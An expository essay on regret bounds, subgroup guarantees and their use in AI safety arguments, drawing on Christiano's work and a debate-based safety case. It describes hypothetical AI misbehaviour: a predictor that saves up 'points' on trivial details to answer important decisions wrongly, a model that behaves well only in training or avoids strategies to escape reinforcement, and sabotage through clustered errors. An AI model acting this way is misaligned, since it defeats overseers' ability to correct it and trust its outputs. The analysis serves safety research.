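Suppose a learner runs Hedge on 10,000 emails with 100 spam filters as candidates and keeps the filter from a random round. The seller's bound depends only on the number of candidates and rounds, so it also applies here and limits the expected excess risk to at most 0.0152. A filter that matches the best one on ordinary email but misfiles every hospital email has an excess risk of at most 0.001, about a fifteenth of what the bound allows.

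Let $p$ be the frequency of important instances, and let $E_{\text{ord}}$ and $E_{\text{imp}}$ be the average excess loss on ordinary and important ones. Then

$$\text{excess risk} = (1-p)\,E_{\text{ord}} + p\,E_{\text{imp}}.$$

If the best filter overall is also the best on each kind of email, neither term can be negative. The second term is then at most the total, so

$$E_{\text{imp}} \le \frac{0.0152}{0.001} = 15.2.$$

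No loss exceeds 1, so this bound is vacuous. Treating the hospital email as a change of distribution doesn't help either, because the total variation distance between hospital email and all email is 0.999.

More practice improves the guarantee for hospital emails, but slowly. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.01 on them, the overall excess risk has to be at most 0.00001, and Hedge's bound gets that low only after about 23 billion emails. The bound falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so making it 1,000 times smaller takes a million times as many rounds. If the learner ran Hedge on hospital emails alone, about 23,000 of them would be enough, and those would turn up among about 23 million emails. Using the overall average to bound the risk on hospital emails therefore takes 1,000 times as much data.

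A bound that falls like $1/T$ doesn't have this problem. If the Perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes on any sequence of emails, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% on hospital emails takes 2.5 million emails by either route.

### A predictor that saves up points

The division by $p$ fails if the best predictor in the comparison class isn't the best on every kind of instance. The learner can then make up for bad decisions on some kinds of instance with good ones on others, and its total excess risk can be negative, as with improper learners.

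In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers what people could safely build from a powerful predictor, which requires a precise definition of predicting well. He prefers an online guarantee to a one-shot guarantee, which he calls a batch guarantee. He thinks the online guarantee is almost as easy to achieve, and that the batch guarantee is nearly impossible to use rigorously in practice because the data after training usually have a different distribution from the training data. On this view, online-to-batch conversion produces a less useful guarantee than the one it starts with.

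But an online guarantee limits only the total error over a sequence. In Christiano's example, a predictor does at least as well as any human over the whole sequence, and can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. It gives itself a "point" whenever it gets the detail right, and uses a point to make a completely wrong prediction whenever the decision is important.

Suppose 10,000 predictions include 10 important decisions and 100 trivial details that a human can guess only half the time. The human gets about 50 details wrong and everything else right. The predictor gets only the 10 important decisions wrong, so its regret is about 10 − 50 = −40. A longer run with the same proportions doesn't help, because the predictor's advantage on the details grows faster than its losses on the important decisions.

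Christiano's fix is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself. The comparison class could contain every strategy a human could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear rule that uses the predictor's output as an extra input. One modification follows the predictor on trivial details and human judgement on important decisions. It makes no mistakes in the example, so the predictor's regret against it is 10.

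With this modification in the class, the benchmark is again the best on every kind of instance, and dividing by the frequency works. The result may still be too weak, since a regret bound of 152, for example, would allow all 10 important decisions to be wrong.

Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying". He considers the predictor's behaviour in the example very unnatural, and thinks a theory shouldn't need a special device to exclude it. He also points out that online guarantees only crudely describe how real algorithms perform. He is sceptical of training a system on questions with known answers and then relying on it for questions that nobody can answer. Many models fit the known answers, and the training data don't determine which of them the system will learn.

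### Weighting the losses

Another way to protect important decisions is to make mistakes on them count more. Suppose a mistake on a hospital email counts $W$ times. The losses now range from 0 to $W$, so Hedge's bound on average regret rises to $0.0152\,W$. The hospital emails contribute $pW E_{\text{imp}}$ to the weighted excess risk, which gives

$$E_{\text{imp}} \le \frac{0.0152\,W}{pW} = 15.2.$$

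The weight cancels out, and the bound for ordinary email is now $W$ times worse.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it uses only the range of the losses, and large losses are rare. For losses that are never negative, Hedge also satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T] \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac\eta2 \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E[\ell_t^2],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss of the learner's pick in round $t$. Give hospital emails a weight of $1/p = 1{,}000$ and leave ordinary ones at 1. The expected squared loss in a round is then at most about $1/p$, and with the best learning rate the average regret is at most about

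$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{pT}}.$$

For an excess of 0.01 on hospital emails, this requires about 92 million emails instead of 23 billion. That is only four times as many as a learner would need if it trained on hospital emails alone, and the same bound also covers ordinary email.

Even with weighting, the learner is compared with a single filter across all emails. If one filter is best for hospital emails and another for newsletters, the learner only has to match the one that does best on both kinds combined.

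### A guarantee for every group

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, give each group its own benchmark. A sleeping expert is a rule that makes predictions in some rounds and abstains in the others. Algorithms for sleeping experts do nearly as well as each expert over the rounds in which that expert was awake. Blum and Lykouris make a copy of every rule for every group and keep each copy awake only for members of its group. If $T_g$ rounds involve group $g$ and there are $N$ copies in total, the regret on that group is at most of order

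$$\sqrt{T_g \ln N}$$

on any sequence. The total number of rounds doesn't appear, so a large majority can't hide failures on a small group.

The groups may overlap, and the guarantee still holds for each one. For example, a hospital email may also be in Spanish. Running a separate learner for every combination of groups would also work, but 20 groups have about a million combinations, most of which would have hardly any data.

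Human judgement can be one of the experts, awake only for important decisions. This addresses Christiano's example, because points from trivial details no longer count towards the important group. But 10 important decisions are too few for a strong guarantee, because the bound for 100 experts is 6.8 mistakes even without its constant factor.

The method also requires a mistake to count the same in every group. Blum and Lykouris prove that if each group instead wants a low average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, the groups' aims can be incompatible. Suppose 100 loan applicants belong to both of two groups, half of them would repay, and nobody can tell which half. The first group also has 950 members who will clearly repay, and the second has 950 who clearly won't. Granting the 100 loans gives the first group a false-positive rate of 100%, because its only members who won't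 repay are the 50 among those applicants. Refusing them gives it a false-negative rate of only 5%. For the second group, granting the loans gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and refusing them gives a false-negative rate of 100%. At least one group's average is therefore always 26% or more, although either group could have had 2.5% if the decision had been made for it alone.

Partial feedback weakens the guarantee for small groups. A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. One of Blum and Lykouris's methods for this case has regret of order $T^{1/6}\sqrt{T_g\ln N}$. With a million applicants and a group of 1,000, this bound is ten times the one for full feedback.

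Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, convert such a learner into a one-shot predictor. One of their motivating examples is a classifier for lung cancer that has good overall accuracy because it makes most of its mistakes on a rare, aggressive type. Their method has three steps:

1. Use half of the data to estimate how common each group is, and set the learning rates accordingly.
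2. Run a sleeping-experts version of Hedge on the other half, with one expert for each pair of a predictor and a group.
3. For a new case, pick a random round and use the weights that the learner would have given the awake experts in that round.

The usual conversion has one objective, but this one has to work for all groups at once. To estimate the risk on group $g$, the proof divides each loss on a member by the group's frequency $P(g)$ and counts every other loss as zero. The resulting losses are large but rarely differ from zero. An inequality that uses their variance therefore keeps the main error at order $\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/(nP(g))}$, where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups. With $K$ predictors and no group rarer than $\gamma$, a number of examples of order

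$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}\ln\frac{K|\mathcal G|}{\delta}$$

is enough for an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on every group, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving the frequency of the rarest group therefore doubles the data requirement, whereas going through Hedge's average bound quadruples it.

The constants are large, so with 100 filters, two groups and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only after about 65,000 emails from a group. Tosh and Hsu also propose a simpler method, which starts with the best overall predictor and adds exceptions for groups where another predictor does clearly better. Its data requirement grows like $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^2)$, so rare groups again require much more data.

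All these methods need a list of the groups in advance and some examples from each. They can't help with a kind of decision that never came up during training.

### After training stops

An online guarantee covers a learner that receives feedback and keeps updating. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether a good regret bound would protect a trained system from any change in its inputs after deployment. Christiano replied that the bound concerns the average over a long sequence. The system could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, and if the failure was catastrophic, the correction would generally come too late.

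Dai then suggested using up the regret during training. If a learner's regret has already reached the bound, its regret can grow very little more. For example, the bound $\sqrt{T\ln 100/2}$ rises by less than 1 between 10,000 and 10,100 rounds. Christiano agreed with this reading of the theorem but considered the plan infeasible, because one would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

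Dai answered that without such a plan, a learner whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong. Christiano accepted this too. He wanted to use the guarantee only for tasks that a system performs repeatedly, where the average matters, such as testing whether another AI model is robust. If the tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but this doesn't mean the model under test fails on 10% of its inputs.

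Dai's last worry was that regret the system had not incurred during training might be incurred after deployment, when human feedback could be very slow compared with the AI. Christiano agreed that a system might then need more training data, as any machine-learning system might, but he was fairly optimistic that training could make this unnecessary.

### Settings that tolerate errors

Christiano later described the situations in which an average is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, and let $k$ be the delay before the system has learned from it. The aim is to come within order

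$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

of the total that a system with the intended goals would achieve over $T$ decisions. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before much harm occurs. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, $\rho$ would be as large as the total at stake and the bound would be useless.

Gradient descent has a regret bound of this kind for convex losses. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof. He also warns that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous, because things can get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

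Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on this definition. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and the outcome of the human-judged debate determines their rewards. The argument makes four claims:

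1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on online learning. Debates evaluate every answer and action during use, and the developers retrain the system at regular intervals. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a continuous version of the argument would give a regret of order

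$$\rho k\sqrt T + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$, because further training doesn't remove mistakes that the debates fail to detect. If $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=0.001$, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, ignoring constants, and the second is larger from then on.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotaging a research project would take many bad actions. Suppose sabotage takes 100 bad actions, and the agent performs 10,000 actions per project with an average error rate of 0.1%, or 10 errors per project. If the errors were independent, 100 in one project would be practically impossible. But an agent that made no errors in nine projects and 100 in the tenth would have the same average. So the argument also needs evidence that errors don't cluster, or that retraining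 would stop such a cluster in time.

The finished paper matters more than any single action, so it gets an extra check. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing one debate, it would have a 0.001% chance of passing five independent debates. If the same flaw misled the judge every time, the chance would still be 10%.

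Buhl and colleagues don't think that current techniques can support a strong version of this argument. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. When a few errors could be disastrous, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because a system that behaved well only during training could do its damage before anyone corrected it. Buhl and colleagues expect that evaluating many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out would help with the third claim but not completely make the fourth hold.

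A learner can also ask for help before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that can call on a mentor, as an AI surgeon might call on a human doctor who is ready to take over. The agent can then learn to avoid a disastrous action without trying it.
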